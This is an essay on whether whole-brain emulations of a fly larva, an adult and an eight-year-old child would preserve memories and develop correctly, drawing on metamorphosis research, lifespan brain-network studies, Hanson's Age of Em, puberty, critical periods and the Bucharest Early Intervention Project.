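
### Do memories survive?

On this evidence, a larva's memories should not last into adulthood. But in 1994 Tully and colleagues reported that flies trained as larvae to associate a smell with an electric shock still remembered the association as adults. The question stayed open for three decades.

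In *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026) tested again whether flies keep a larval smell memory into adulthood. They trained larvae in five spaced sessions, which produced a memory that was still measurable five hours later. Larvae given the same training showed no preference between the two smells as adults. The team then repeated the experiment with flies whose Kenyon cells, the smell-carrying neurons of the mushroom bodies, had a defective response to ecdysone. These cells largely failed to prune, so their larval branches persisted in the adult brain, but the memory still disappeared. The memory also disappeared when the punishment was concentrated salt instead of a shock.

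This is fairly strong evidence against lasting memories of this type, but Poppinga and colleagues tested their adults slightly later than Tully's group did, so a memory might have survived for the first couple of days. They also cannot tell whether the memory is gone or the adult just cannot retrieve it. And the neurons connected to the Kenyon cells may have rewired as usual even when the Kenyon cells did not.

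Moths seem to retain memories through metamorphosis better than fruit flies do. Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, gave tobacco hornworm caterpillars shocks along with the smell of ethyl acetate. About a month later, 77% of the 27 moths from the group trained in the last caterpillar stage chose clean air over the smell. Washing the pupae did not remove the effect, so leftover traces of the chemical cannot explain it. Caterpillars trained two stages earlier still avoided the smell just before pupating, but not as moths. That second group had only 15 moths, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated.

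Blackiston and colleagues suggest that late training may store the memory in neurons that form late and survive metamorphosis intact. Truman and colleagues point out that moths hatch with a more complete nervous system than fruit flies, so they have less need to give neurons temporary larval jobs. On either explanation, a memory's survival depends on how much of the adult's circuit already exists when the animal learns, so an emulator could not assume that memories always survive metamorphosis or that they never do.

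### An emulated larva without hormones

Suppose someone scanned a larva shortly before it pupated and built a model from the map, as Shiu and colleagues did for the adult. Given a virtual body, the model might crawl and feed. If it also had a learning rule, it could learn new smells for a thousand subjective years. It would still be a larva, because a rule that only adjusts existing connections cannot create neurons, kill them or send their fibres to other parts of the brain. The model would never develop the adult's last class of Kenyon cells, which forms during metamorphosis in a real fly.

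To simulate metamorphosis, the model would need a separate response to ecdysone for each type of cell, as well as a number for the hormone's level. During the same metamorphosis, one dopamine neuron dies, another keeps its larval branches almost intact, and others prune theirs and regrow them elsewhere. Some of these responses also depend on neighbouring cells. Truman and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking the hormone's action in Kenyon cells also stopped a large neuron connected to them from pruning, although nobody had interfered with that neuron directly. The model would also need stem cells that resume dividing on schedule and, like a model of human puberty, a body that releases the hormone.

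The flies with the defective hormone response are close to a direct test of this argument. Their Kenyon cells went through all of metamorphosis in animals that grew wings and legs and emerged as adults, but several days later the cells still had much of their larval shape.

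## An adult scanned once and run for centuries

Unlike the larva, a human adult has nearly finished maturing. A scan copies the results, so an adult should be the easiest person to upload. But running her for 300 years is much harder than running her for an afternoon, because small errors and omissions have longer to build up.

### What the scan preserves

A scan records the brain's structure but not its activity, though long-term memory and personality may survive this loss. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops, and the patients keep both without major damage. *Structural brain preservation* treats these operations, along with avalanche victims who survived cardiac arrest, as evidence that the brain's structure encodes long-term memory and personality. Short-term memory seems to depend more on temporary states of the cells, so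 an upload might not remember the last minutes before her scan.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories could be read from a static copy of a brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?*, and 230 finished. Thirty-three of the 312 specialized in the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, rather than molecular details. But only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a particular memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its biomolecules, while 32% disagreed.

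Respondents also estimated the probability that an animal's brain, if perfectly preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cold, would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median describes neither group well. The median probability that an emulation would accurately reproduce the animal's long-term memory was 40% if scientists had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the cells of that particular animal. The 40% is the better guide for people, because nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain.

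Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, so the sample may not be typical. One of the survey's authors also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Still, the respondents' median date for an even chance of a human emulation was 2125, while Schons and the Allen Institute expect one within a few decades.

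Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about memories the animal already had. An upload who runs for centuries also has to form new ones without ruining the old. Suppose the software weakens every synapse by 0.01% a day more than a real brain would, and nothing corrects the error. After n days, the fraction of the original strength that remains is

0.9999ⁿ

She would lose less than 4% in the first year, which she might not notice, and 31% over ten years. After 300 years, about 0.002% would remain. Living brains have mechanisms that keep their overall activity within bounds. A long-running emulation would need them too, but an afternoon's test could not show whether they worked.

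Memories may also move between neurons over time. The Transmitter describes a panel of memory scientists who had to agree on what "storage" and "drift" meant before they could debate the question. Some of them think of a memory as a set of strengthened synapses, while others study how the activity that represents something shifts from one group of neurons to another. If memories do drift, an accurate scan would not be enough, because the emulation would also need whatever keeps them readable as they move.

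### The changes still ahead of an adult

Adult brains keep changing, though more slowly than children's. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) looked for the ages at which the direction of change shifts. They collected 4,216 brain scans from nine datasets and analysed 3,802, one per person, for people from birth to age 90. The scans used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. From this, software estimated which of 90 brain regions are connected by fibres, and each brain was represented as a network of those connections.

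The team cut every network down to the same number of connections and calculated 12 measures of its organisation. These included global efficiency, which is high when a signal can get from any region to any other in few steps, and modularity, which is high when the network divides neatly into separate groups. They averaged the measures at each age and used a statistical method to compress them into three dimensions, producing a curve that showed how the networks changed over a human life. Because the method's settings affect the curve's shape, they repeated this with 968 different settings and identified the ages at which the curves turned most often.

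The turning points were at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. The network's overall efficiency rises from 9 to 32, then slowly declines while links between neighbouring regions strengthen. Mousley and colleagues call 32 the strongest turning point of the four. At 66 no measure reverses direction, but modularity becomes the best indicator of age. After 83 almost no measure correlates reliably with age, perhaps because only 93 people in the sample were that old.

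An adult scanned at 25 would therefore have one large change in her wiring still to come, while one scanned at 40 would have mostly gradual decline ahead. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* is consistent with this. It reports that a different MRI measure, a marker of insulation in the brain's outer layer, stays fairly level from about age 37 to 69.

The turning points are less precise than they look. When Mousley and colleagues fitted their curves with more or less flexible equations, the turns near 10, 30 and 80 mostly stayed the same, but the middle of life changed more. *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan* notes that tracing fibres from diffusion MRI is also uncertain over long distances. Each person appears in the data only once, so the 80-year-olds differ from the 30-year-olds in schooling and childhood health as well as in age. The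 same problem misled early research on intelligence. Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.3 Exploring Intelligence (and Wisdom)* explains that comparing age groups at a single time makes ageing look worse than it is, because older generations had less schooling and practice at taking tests. The Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in the early 1960s, therefore followed the same people over time.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason quickly about unfamiliar problems. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *31.1 Stability or Change?*, crystallised intelligence rises into old age. Fluid intelligence starts to fall in the twenties or thirties, slowly until about 75 and faster after that. The Center for Retirement Research's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive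 Ability and Age* reports that most everyday activities use both, so older people often do well at work despite slower reasoning.

On average, people also become more conscientious, more agreeable and less anxious from their twenties into middle age, with the largest changes early on. Mousley and colleagues mention earlier research in which both intelligence and personality level off during the long phase between ages 32 and 66. Plenty of people, however, become more anxious or less agreeable.

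### Ageing without a body

An upload would keep the changes that come from experience, and her makers could leave out those that come from a deteriorating body. But many changes in adult life probably come from both.

| Change | Likely cause | What happens in an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Long fibres finish gaining insulation, around age 30 | Maturation | Continues only in a growing emulation |
| Vocabulary and expertise increase | Experience | Continues in a learning or growing emulation |
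| White matter and neurons decline in late life | Bodily ageing | Stops unless the makers model it |
| Reasoning slows from the twenties or thirties | Unclear, probably both | Uncertain |
| Personality becomes calmer and more conscientious | Unclear, probably both | Uncertain |

The turn at 66 is the one an upload would be most likely to skip. Mousley and colleagues connect it with faster loss of white matter, and they note that high blood pressure and dementia become more common in the early sixties. A learning emulation has no blood pressure, and one scanned at 70 would start with whatever damage the scan had recorded but would not get worse.

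A growing emulation is more awkward because some of the cellular processes it models also cause decay. Immune cells in the brain, for example, help remove synapses and clear debris, but they also contribute to inflammation. The makers would need to know which effects to keep. They would also have to decide whether a woman's virtual body goes through menopause, which changes the hormones that reach her brain. Leaving all of this out would be simpler, but it would make the emulation more like a learning one, and someone scanned at 25 might never finish maturing.

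### Hanson's old workers

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed forecast of what happens to long-lived uploads in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He imagines an economy in which brain emulations, or ems, do almost all the work. Because ems are cheap to copy, competition pushes their wages down towards the cost of their hardware. Employers copy the most productive workers at their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more, depending on the job. He expects these older ems to be more trusting, more conscientious and less inclined to crime than younger people. Within "a subjective few centuries", their minds become too inflexible to compete with younger ems, and they retire.

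Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. Calendar time is subjective time divided by speed:

300 years / 1,000 = 0.3 years, or about 110 days

An em could therefore start work in January and be three centuries older by late April. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Hanson described a shorter career of "perhaps a subjective century", which would take about 37 days. At the speed of the Fudan model, 300 subjective years would take 36,000 calendar years, so his forecast depends on hardware about 120,000 times faster.

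Retired ems slow down to save money. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so one that slows from 1,000 times human speed to human speed needs a thousandth of the hardware. Slowing down makes each calendar day cheaper, but not each subjective day. Hanson also thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something else replaces it. In that time, a retiree at human speed would experience two years at most, and one at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than a day. He recognises that an unstable civilisation limits how long retirees can expect to live. Still, the "comfortable indefinite retirement" in a passage of the book that Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib (2016) could be quite short for the person living it, unless whatever follows the em era keeps the retirees running.

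A peak at 50 or later is plausible for some jobs and late for others. Dan Hamermesh, interviewed in CEPR's *Economists growing old* (2023), looked at economists with at least five papers in the leading journals. Their output peaked about ten years after the PhD and then declined slowly, and very few still published there after 60. VoxEU cites Harvey Lehman's older finding that mathematicians do their best work early, while many artists and humanists do theirs much later. The Stanford Center on Longevity describes an index by Gignac and Zajenkowski that combines mental abilities with qualities such as financial literacy and moral reasoning. The index peaks between 55 and 60, close to Hanson's figure, but the result depends on how much weight it gives experience.

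None of this separates the effects of a worker's experience from those of her body's condition. If economists slow down because their brains age, an em economist might peak at 70 or 150. But they may slow down because tenure gives them less reason to compete for space in top journals. *Age and the productivity of professors* (Lemire, 2019) cites work by Kyvik and Olsen in which the productivity gap between older and younger science professors disappeared over a few decades. Biology can hardly have changed that fast, so at least some of the earlier gap probably came from how universities worked.

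### Would three centuries make a mind inflexible?

Hanson predicts inflexibility even without bodily ageing. He argues that any complex system that adapts to one set of conditions, whether a brain, software, a product design or a species, becomes harder to adapt to others. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he explains this by distinguishing content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest of a system, from architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. For example, a lawyer can learn a new statute in an afternoon, but if her country replaced its whole legal system, forty years of habits about what counts as a good argument might get in her way, and a new graduate could overtake her.

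Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, thinks software doesn't have to become less flexible as it ages, and therefore minds don't either. The core of the Linux operating system has grown to over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than when it began. Programmers keep it flexible by dividing the code into parts that they can change separately. Lemire thinks the brain is similarly divided, since a stroke can leave someone blind but still able to walk. He attributes much of human mental decline to physical damage, which an artificial mind would not suffer. He also doubts that a larger store of memories has to slow thinking down, because searching a well-ordered database six times as large might take only two or three more steps.

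Hanson replied that Linux and similar systems last because their basic architecture happens to suit a stable problem, and that people start again from scratch when the problem changes enough. Andre Vellino, commenting on Lemire's post, supported Hanson with the example of Nortel's telephone switch software, which became more brittle as it grew because its parts depended so heavily on one another.

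So the argument depends largely on whether a brain is more like Linux or more like a telephone switch. In a mailing-list exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki suggested that an em could keep its most important memories and delete the clutter, because neuroscience would have advanced so far by then. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) answered that nobody knows whether brains are any more modular than ordinary software. He compared the task to cleaning up decades-old programs without the original source code.

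Lemire's example is weaker than it first appears, because Linux stays flexible through thousands of people reorganising it from the outside, and Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to do that to an em. But Hanson's argument doesn't establish how fast an em would decline. It is consistent with a mind becoming inflexible after 80 years or after 10,000, and his own two estimates, a century and a few centuries, differ severalfold. He still defends the general claim about large codebases, most recently in the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), but that claim doesn't establish a rate for ems either.

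Evidence from people cannot settle whether fluid intelligence falls because of experience, as Hanson would expect, or because the brain deteriorates, as Lemire would expect, since both happen as people age. The later rise in crystallised intelligence shows that people can go on adding knowledge for decades, but not that they can reorganise how they think.

Artificial neural networks offer a partial test of Hanson's view that learning alone can cause inflexibility, because their hardware does not wear out the way a brain does. Networks trained on a long series of different tasks often get worse at learning new ones, which supports his view. However, engineers can restore much of the lost ability by resetting a small share of little-used units during training. If something similar worked in an emulated brain, the problem would be fairly easy to fix, although the person might object to having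 parts of her brain reset. These networks use very different learning rules from the brain's, so they are only weak evidence about whether or when an em would become rigid.

An emulated animal would allow a better test. A fruit fly lives for a couple of months, so researchers with a good emulation of an adult fly that could learn could run it for ten fly lifetimes and see whether it still learned new smells as fast as at the start. The current fly model cannot be used for this because its synapses never change.

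### Late stages of thought

Uploads that live much longer than people might reach stages of thought that few people reach. The writer Gordon Worley makes this argument about Hanson's ems. He claims that people's thinking becomes more complex as they gain experience, and he treats the later stages described by Kohlberg, Kegan and the psychologist Michael Commons as roughly equivalent accounts of this. Because most ems would be middle-aged or older, he expects late-stage thinking to be much more common among them than among people today.

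Worley predicts that ems in such a society would cooperate better and have more self-control than people do. They would need fewer written laws, because respected members of the community would settle most disputes, and the main punishment would be exclusion. Their religions would moralise less. He also sees exceptions. An em with a repetitive job might be happier with simpler thoughts, and complex thinking seems to help managers more than people who carry out tasks others have specified.

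The evidence for this is weak. Worley calls his more specific predictions speculative and says they rest largely on his own observations. He claims that late stages come with experience and help people succeed, and his main evidence is that successful people in complex organisations tend to be middle-aged and to show signs of late-stage thinking. But people who think that way may just get promoted more often. His argument also relies on the stage schemes, which are themselves in doubt.

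Age alone is also unlikely to bring most ems to Kohlberg's highest stage, as Worley's argument requires. Most people in rich countries already live past 50, and very few of them reach that stage. If most ems did, either employers must have chosen unusual people to copy, or human thought must change in some important way after its first century. Hanson does expect extreme selection, with most ems descending from a few hundred people, so Worley could be right that most ems would reach the highest stage even if age isn't the reason.

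### Copies that never get older

Most of Hanson's ems would have no chance to develop, because they are what he calls spurs, copies made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but employers give up whatever the copies would have learned.

A spur that its owner deletes is a reset copy. Suppose x(0) is the saved state of a 50-year-old accountant. Each morning the software loads x(0), runs it for a day, and discards the result in the evening. Unlike a fixed emulation, the copy can learn a client's name at nine o'clock and use it at four. But even if the rules of change, F, are perfect, the next copy won't know the client, because it also starts from x(0). If an employer ran a million copies for an hour each, they would have about 114 years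 of experience between them, but none would be more than an hour older than the accountant was when she was saved.

We could therefore infer little about how many ems were growing older from an average age of 50 or more in the em economy. This also weakens Worley's forecast, since a spur can think at a late developmental stage only if the person it came from already did.

Resetting would appeal to an employer who shares Hanson's worry about inflexibility, because a copy that forgets everything never becomes set in its ways, but the copy does go out of date. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so after 110 days an accountant's saved state would be several doublings behind, with old software, old prices and clients who no longer exist. One copy in her line has to keep running, learn what has changed and save a new starting point for the others, and that copy would age three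 centuries in those 110 days.

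## A child scanned at eight

Unlike the accountant, who was an adult when she was scanned, the eight-year-old girl from the first section has at least ten years of development left. Her brain is already close to its adult size, but it still has to lose many of its synapses, finish insulating its long fibres and respond to the hormones of puberty. A scan cannot copy the results of changes that haven't happened yet, so the emulation would have to carry them out itself.

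### What has to change after eight

At eight she has more synapses than she will have at thirty. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher showed this from 1979 onwards by counting synapses in the brains of people who had died at different ages. The visual cortex loses most of its surplus by late childhood, but in 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, keeps losing synapses through the twenties.

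The scan would therefore record many synapses that she is due to lose, without marking which ones. Studies in mice suggest that less active synapses tend to disappear first, and that immune cells called microglia swallow some of them after certain proteins tag them. An emulation needs a rule for choosing which synapses to remove, a timetable that differs between regions, and something that stops the process at the adult level. It also needs realistic activity, since a girl who spent ten years in a dull virtual room would lose different synapses from one who went to school.

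Cells called oligodendrocytes wrap nerve fibres in a fatty substance, myelin, which makes signals travel faster. A signal takes 100 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres at 1 metre a second, but only 10 milliseconds at 10 metres a second. To include this change, a model needs a separate delay for each long connection and a rule for shortening it. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has one fixed delay for every connection, which would be enough for simulating a fly tasting sugar. But in spike-timing-dependent plasticity, whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on which of two neurons fires first, often by a few milliseconds. A signal that arrives 90 milliseconds sooner could strengthen a synapse that it would otherwise have weakened, so a copy whose myelin stopped developing at eight would also learn differently.

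Myelination also depends partly on experience, so a timetable for myelin would not be enough on its own. In 2014 Ian McKenzie, William Richardson and colleagues stopped adult mice from making new oligodendrocytes, and the mice had trouble learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs.

The prefrontal cortex matures late partly because its pruning and insulation finish late. In rodents, another reason is that fibres that carry dopamine are still growing into it during adolescence. A growth rule based on the worm, whose fibres rarely come into contact with new neighbours, would leave the girl's prefrontal cortex without some of its inputs. She would also need these developmental processes for a long time, perhaps until the turning point that Mousley and colleagues found at about age 32.

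### Puberty

Puberty begins in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. One or two thousand neurons there release a hormone called GnRH in pulses. The pulses make the pituitary gland release other hormones, which make the ovaries produce oestrogen. Oestrogen then acts on neurons in many parts of the brain, including those that control GnRH. This system is active for a few months after birth and then goes quiet for years. In girls it usually starts again between 8 and 13, so she might be scanned just before it does. Biologists don't fully understand what ends the pause.

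The emulation would need these neurons, whatever is holding them back, and the parts of the loop outside the skull. It would also need hormone receptors in each type of neuron and the genes those receptors switch on or off. Instead of simulating an ovary, programmers could supply oestrogen on a schedule, as doctors do for girls whose ovaries don't work. But this would work only if the simulated neurons responded to oestrogen as real ones do.

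A scan could easily miss the GnRH neurons, which trigger puberty. A scan that missed all of them would still be more than 99.999% complete, far above the 2025 survey's threshold for a whole brain. The girl would seem normal until about thirteen, when the absence of puberty would become noticeable.

Some people are born in a similar position. In congenital hypogonadotropic hypogonadism, the hypothalamus releases too little GnRH, and without treatment puberty doesn't start or doesn't finish. In one form, Kallmann syndrome, the GnRH neurons form near the nose before birth, as they do in everyone, but never reach the brain. People with the syndrome usually also have little or no sense of smell.

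Without treatment, people who do not go through puberty reach adulthood with little sexual development, low bone density and often little sexual desire. They still finish school, hold jobs and reason as adults, though many are unhappy about looking much younger than they are. Much of the mental change that people attribute to puberty therefore seems to come from age and experience. An emulated girl who never received sex hormones would probably not stay mentally eight, provided the rest of her brain went on maturing.

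There may be subtler effects. In 1982 Daniel Hier and William Crowley compared 19 men who had the condition from birth with 19 healthy men. The two groups did about equally well on verbal tests, but the men with the condition did markedly worse on spatial ones. Men who had lost their hormones after puberty didn't have this difficulty, and testosterone given in adulthood didn't remove it in the men who had the condition from birth, so the hormones may have to arrive at the right age. But the study was small, and men with the congenital condition have usually also lacked the hormones of early infancy, which the girl has already had.

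Cheryl Sisk's group removed the testes of male hamsters either before or after puberty and gave all of them testosterone as adults. The hamsters that had gone without testosterone during adolescence mated less normally. So if the makers of an emulated child left out her hormones and added them ten subjective years later, she might not become the same adult as she would have with hormones during adolescence.

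### Periods that open and close

Timing matters even more for critical periods. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the best-known one in the early 1960s, when they sewed one eye shut in kittens, reopened it weeks later and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. In an ordinary cat, most of these neurons respond to both eyes, though many respond more strongly to one, which is called ocular dominance. In the deprived kittens, almost every neuron responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The kittens were nearly blind in the other eye, although nothing was wrong with the eye itself. When Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of an adult cat, even for months, the cat's neurons still responded to both eyes.

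Children with a squint or a cataract can lose vision in one eye in much the same way. Doctors treat this by patching the good eye, which works best before about age seven.

Inhibition, the damping of neurons by other neurons, opens the critical period in mice. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that lacked one of the two enzymes that make GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Closing an eye at the usual age barely affected their visual cortex. When the team gave them diazepam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, closing an eye shifted the neurons' responses toward the open eye, as it does in normal mice. Hensch and Michela Fagiolini later found that the drug could open the period in these mice even in adulthood. It could also open the period early in normal mice. An adult mouse with immature inhibition can therefore still have its critical period ahead of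 it.

Perineuronal nets also help to close the critical period. These meshes of proteins and sugars harden around many of the inhibitory cells as the period ends. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected an enzyme that digests the nets' sugar chains into the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted the neurons' responses towards the open eye, which normally happens only in younger rats. Several of the same researchers later got a similar result with the antidepressant fluoxetine, which also helped adult rats recover sight in an eye that had been closed since infancy. Trials of the drug in adults with a lazy eye have had mixed results.

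A connectome does not show whether a critical period is open. The scan would also have to record which cells are inhibitory, how much of the GABA-making enzymes they contain, which GABA receptors are at their synapses, and how complete the perineuronal nets around them are. It would need this information for each region, since the critical periods for vision, hearing and language open and close at different ages. Expansion microscopy could show some of this if technicians labelled the right molecules before scanning. Even then, the emulation's makers would need to know how much inhibition is enough to open a critical period in each part of a human brain, and most of the experiments have been done on the visual cortex of rodents and cats.

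The makers could use her age to guess which critical periods are still open. This would work decently for a typical child but poorly for one with an unusual early life, since animals raised in the dark can have a visual critical period long after the normal age. If the model closed a period too early, she could permanently miss the learning that depends on it. If it left her visual period open and a software fault blanked her left eye for a few subjective months, she could lose the use of that eye even after someone fixed the fault.

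### The Bucharest study

Light is easy to supply, but children also need someone to look after them. The best evidence comes from Romania, where tens of thousands of abandoned children were living in institutions around 2000. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review, reports that in earlier research, children adopted out of institutions at later ages generally had lower IQs, but families may have chosen the healthier children first.

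The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. Its researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons, leaving 136 aged between 6 and 31 months. They drew numbers from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families and which would remain in care as usual. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 families and paid and supported them. The team also followed 72 children from the same city who had always lived with their parents.

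The fostered children did better than those assigned to usual care, but they did not catch up with children raised at home. At four and a half, their average IQ was 81, compared with 73 for the usual-care group and 109 for the children raised at home. Humphreys, King and colleagues (*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, 2022) retested 95 of the institutionalised children at eighteen. The fostered group averaged about 73, still 9 points ahead of the usual-care group, while the children raised at home averaged about 95. These figures probably understate the benefit of living with a family, because the researchers counted every child in the original group even though the authorities kept moving children after the random assignment. By eighteen, all but 13 of those assigned to usual care had been placed with a family.

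Children who went to foster families earlier did better at first:

| Age at placement | Children tested at 42 months | Average score at 42 months | Average IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 14 | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| 18–24 months | 16 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 24–30 months | 22 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

The four groups are small, and the differences among them at 54 months could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for a critical period that ends at two. The researchers preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier placement was better. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), which combines 7,088 measurements from nearly twenty years, found that the advantage of early placement shrank with time. For cognitive, physical and brain measures together, the advantage was clear at 42 months and at eight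 years, but by sixteen it was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Some of the advantage in IQ may last. Humphreys and colleagues found that IQ at eighteen was about 0.8 points lower for each month of delay in placement, a result at the edge of significance.

Early care also affected how the children's brains changed many years later. *Early deprivation alters structural brain development from middle childhood to adolescence* (Sheridan, Mukerji and colleagues, 2022) found that foster care affected brain structure most in the prefrontal cortex and in the fibres connecting it to the parietal cortex. A figure from the paper, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Early deprivation continues to affect brain development well into adolescence, researchers find* (2022), shows regions where the cortex thinned more between ages 9 and 16 in the fostered children. The cortex normally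 thins at that age, and the fostered children's development looked more like that of children who had never lived in an institution, according to the Stress and Development Lab's *SD Lab research shows early-life deprivation related to institutional rearing in childhood*.

Two eight-year-olds could differ in how fast their cortex thins from then on because of how adults treated them before they were three. A growth rule for emulated children that was fitted to the average child would be wrong for both, unless the scan recorded whatever the early experience had left behind, and nobody knows what that is. MRI cannot identify it, because a cortex can look thinner after either losing synapses or gaining myelin.

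The girl had a family for eight years, so her scan would include the benefits. *Relation of Childhood Home Environment to Cortical Thickness in Late Adolescence* (Avants, Hackman and colleagues, 2015) found that the stimulation children had at home at age four predicted the thickness of parts of their cortex in late adolescence, while their experience at eight did not. She may still need a home, because the study measured ordinary differences between homes, and an upload could have no home at all.

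The Bucharest data suggest that care continues to matter. More than half of the fostered children had left their original foster family by the last assessment. At eight, there was no clear difference between the children who had moved and those who had stayed, but at sixteen those who had stayed scored higher on the combined measures and had fewer psychiatric symptoms. The moves were not random, and difficult children may be more likely to lose a placement, although the two groups had looked alike as toddlers.

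Humphreys and colleagues also tried to find out why foster care raised IQ. The quality of care that observers saw in early childhood statistically accounted for 49% of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment to a carer for 71%. The two overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Height, weight and head size did not account for the effect. A virtual home with good food, toys and lessons might therefore still lack what matters most, which is a good carer to whom the child is securely attached.

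### A childhood in 3.65 days

Suppose her makers run her at 1,000 times human speed, like Hanson's typical em. Ten years of her life would then take

10 × 365 days / 1,000 = 3.65 days

Her biological parents could not raise her. A bedtime story that took her mother ten minutes to read would last a week for the girl. If her mother then slept for eight hours, the girl would live through eleven months. Faults would also be hard to deal with. If her left eye went blank in the evening and an engineer repaired it the next morning, she would spend most of a year seeing with one eye.

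So whoever raises her has to run at her speed. Hanson estimates that ems this fast need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from farther away would be noticeably late. He also expects intelligent artificial characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds. Her carers, teachers and friends would therefore mostly be other ems on hardware in the same city. Some of the friends would have to be children, who would need carers of their own.

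The obvious caregiver would be an uploaded copy of her mother, if her mother were willing to undergo a brain scan that would probably kill her and to spend ten subjective years raising the girl. An employer might prefer to save money by using copies of one excellent nanny, reset each morning. The nanny would always be rested, patient and well trained, but she would remember none of her earlier days with the girl, who would remember them all. The Bucharest results give some reason to think this would go badly, since it is hard to imagine a child forming a secure attachment to someone who meets her for the first time every morning.

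Her makers could instead run her at human speed and let her parents raise her. On Hanson's assumptions, ten subjective years should cost about the same either way. But if the em era is as short as he expects, at human speed she would be nine or ten when it ended, so anyone who wanted her as a worker would have a strong reason to speed her up.

### Testing a copy that has not grown up yet

Researchers could check how good the copy was before she grew up by using the large battery of tests that Linssen and Koene propose for uploads. Some compare the simulated network's activity with a real brain's, for instance how often neurons fire and whether they fire in step. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, along with questions about the person's own past. The aim is to match the original rather than to score well, so the upload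 of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They suggest giving the first battery right after the upload, because a person's goals and personality may change once she has left her body, and later tests would mix those changes with errors in the copy. This is sensible for an adult, but it means testing a child before any of the processes in question has had time to have much effect.

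Tests on the first day would reveal little about whether the emulation would develop correctly. Suppose a region of her cortex should lose 40% of its synapses between eight and eighteen, at a steady rate of about 0.014% a day. If the model removed them twice as fast, she would lose an extra 0.014% on the first day, which no test of memory or language could detect, but by eighteen she would have lost 64% instead of 40%. Missing GnRH neurons or oestrogen receptors would have no effect at all on the first day.

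An adult upload's test scores can be compared with those the original got the week before, but there is no original to compare the girl with at eighteen, because the scan destroyed her brain at eight. Her makers could compare her with other teenagers, but ordinary teenagers vary a great deal. If she started puberty at twelve and a half, that could be when she would always have started, or it could be a two-year error. An unscanned identical twin would be a much better comparison, though twins also become less alike as they grow up.

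Linssen and Koene suggest checking a simulation's settings by running versions with different settings and comparing the results. The makers could do the same with rules of growth. At 1,000 times human speed, they could raise twenty copies under twenty sets of rules in less than four days, though this would mean putting twenty people through a childhood. If all twenty turned out much alike, the uncertain details would matter less, but if they turned out differently, the makers still wouldn't know which set of rules was right.

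Starting with animals would make more sense. Laboratories can breed mice that are almost genetically identical, scan one when it is young, let its siblings grow up and compare them with the emulation. This would catch the worst mistakes before anyone scanned a child, though it would not show that the rules worked for people.

### Would anyone scan a child?

Hanson predicts that the first people scanned will be adults at the peak of their careers, whose brains the scans will destroy, and that later scans will be of young people who are "better able to learn". If he is right that old ems become inflexible, the em economy would need a supply of fresh minds.

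An em economy would need few children, because ems can train one copy and then duplicate it, which spreads the cost of training. If a million workers descended from one girl, her ten-year upbringing would come to about five minutes per worker. Hanson also expects employers to want trainees to vary widely, so that they can copy the best. They might raise copies of the same eight-year-old in many different homes and keep the one who turned out most useful. He thinks em children will be rare and often something like celebrities, since many later copies will know the details of their lives.

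The blogger Peter McCluskey agrees that young ems would adapt better and be more productive than people uploaded as adults. In *Will young ems be created?* (2016), he doubts that law and politics would accommodate them as easily as Hanson assumes. Ems may soon outnumber humans, but farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers without interfering much in how they governed themselves, and em governments might not want to change human laws. He expects nearly every country to treat the destructive scan of a healthy person as murder by default. Human laws also change so slowly by em standards that thousands of subjective years could pass for ems before most countries did much to change this.

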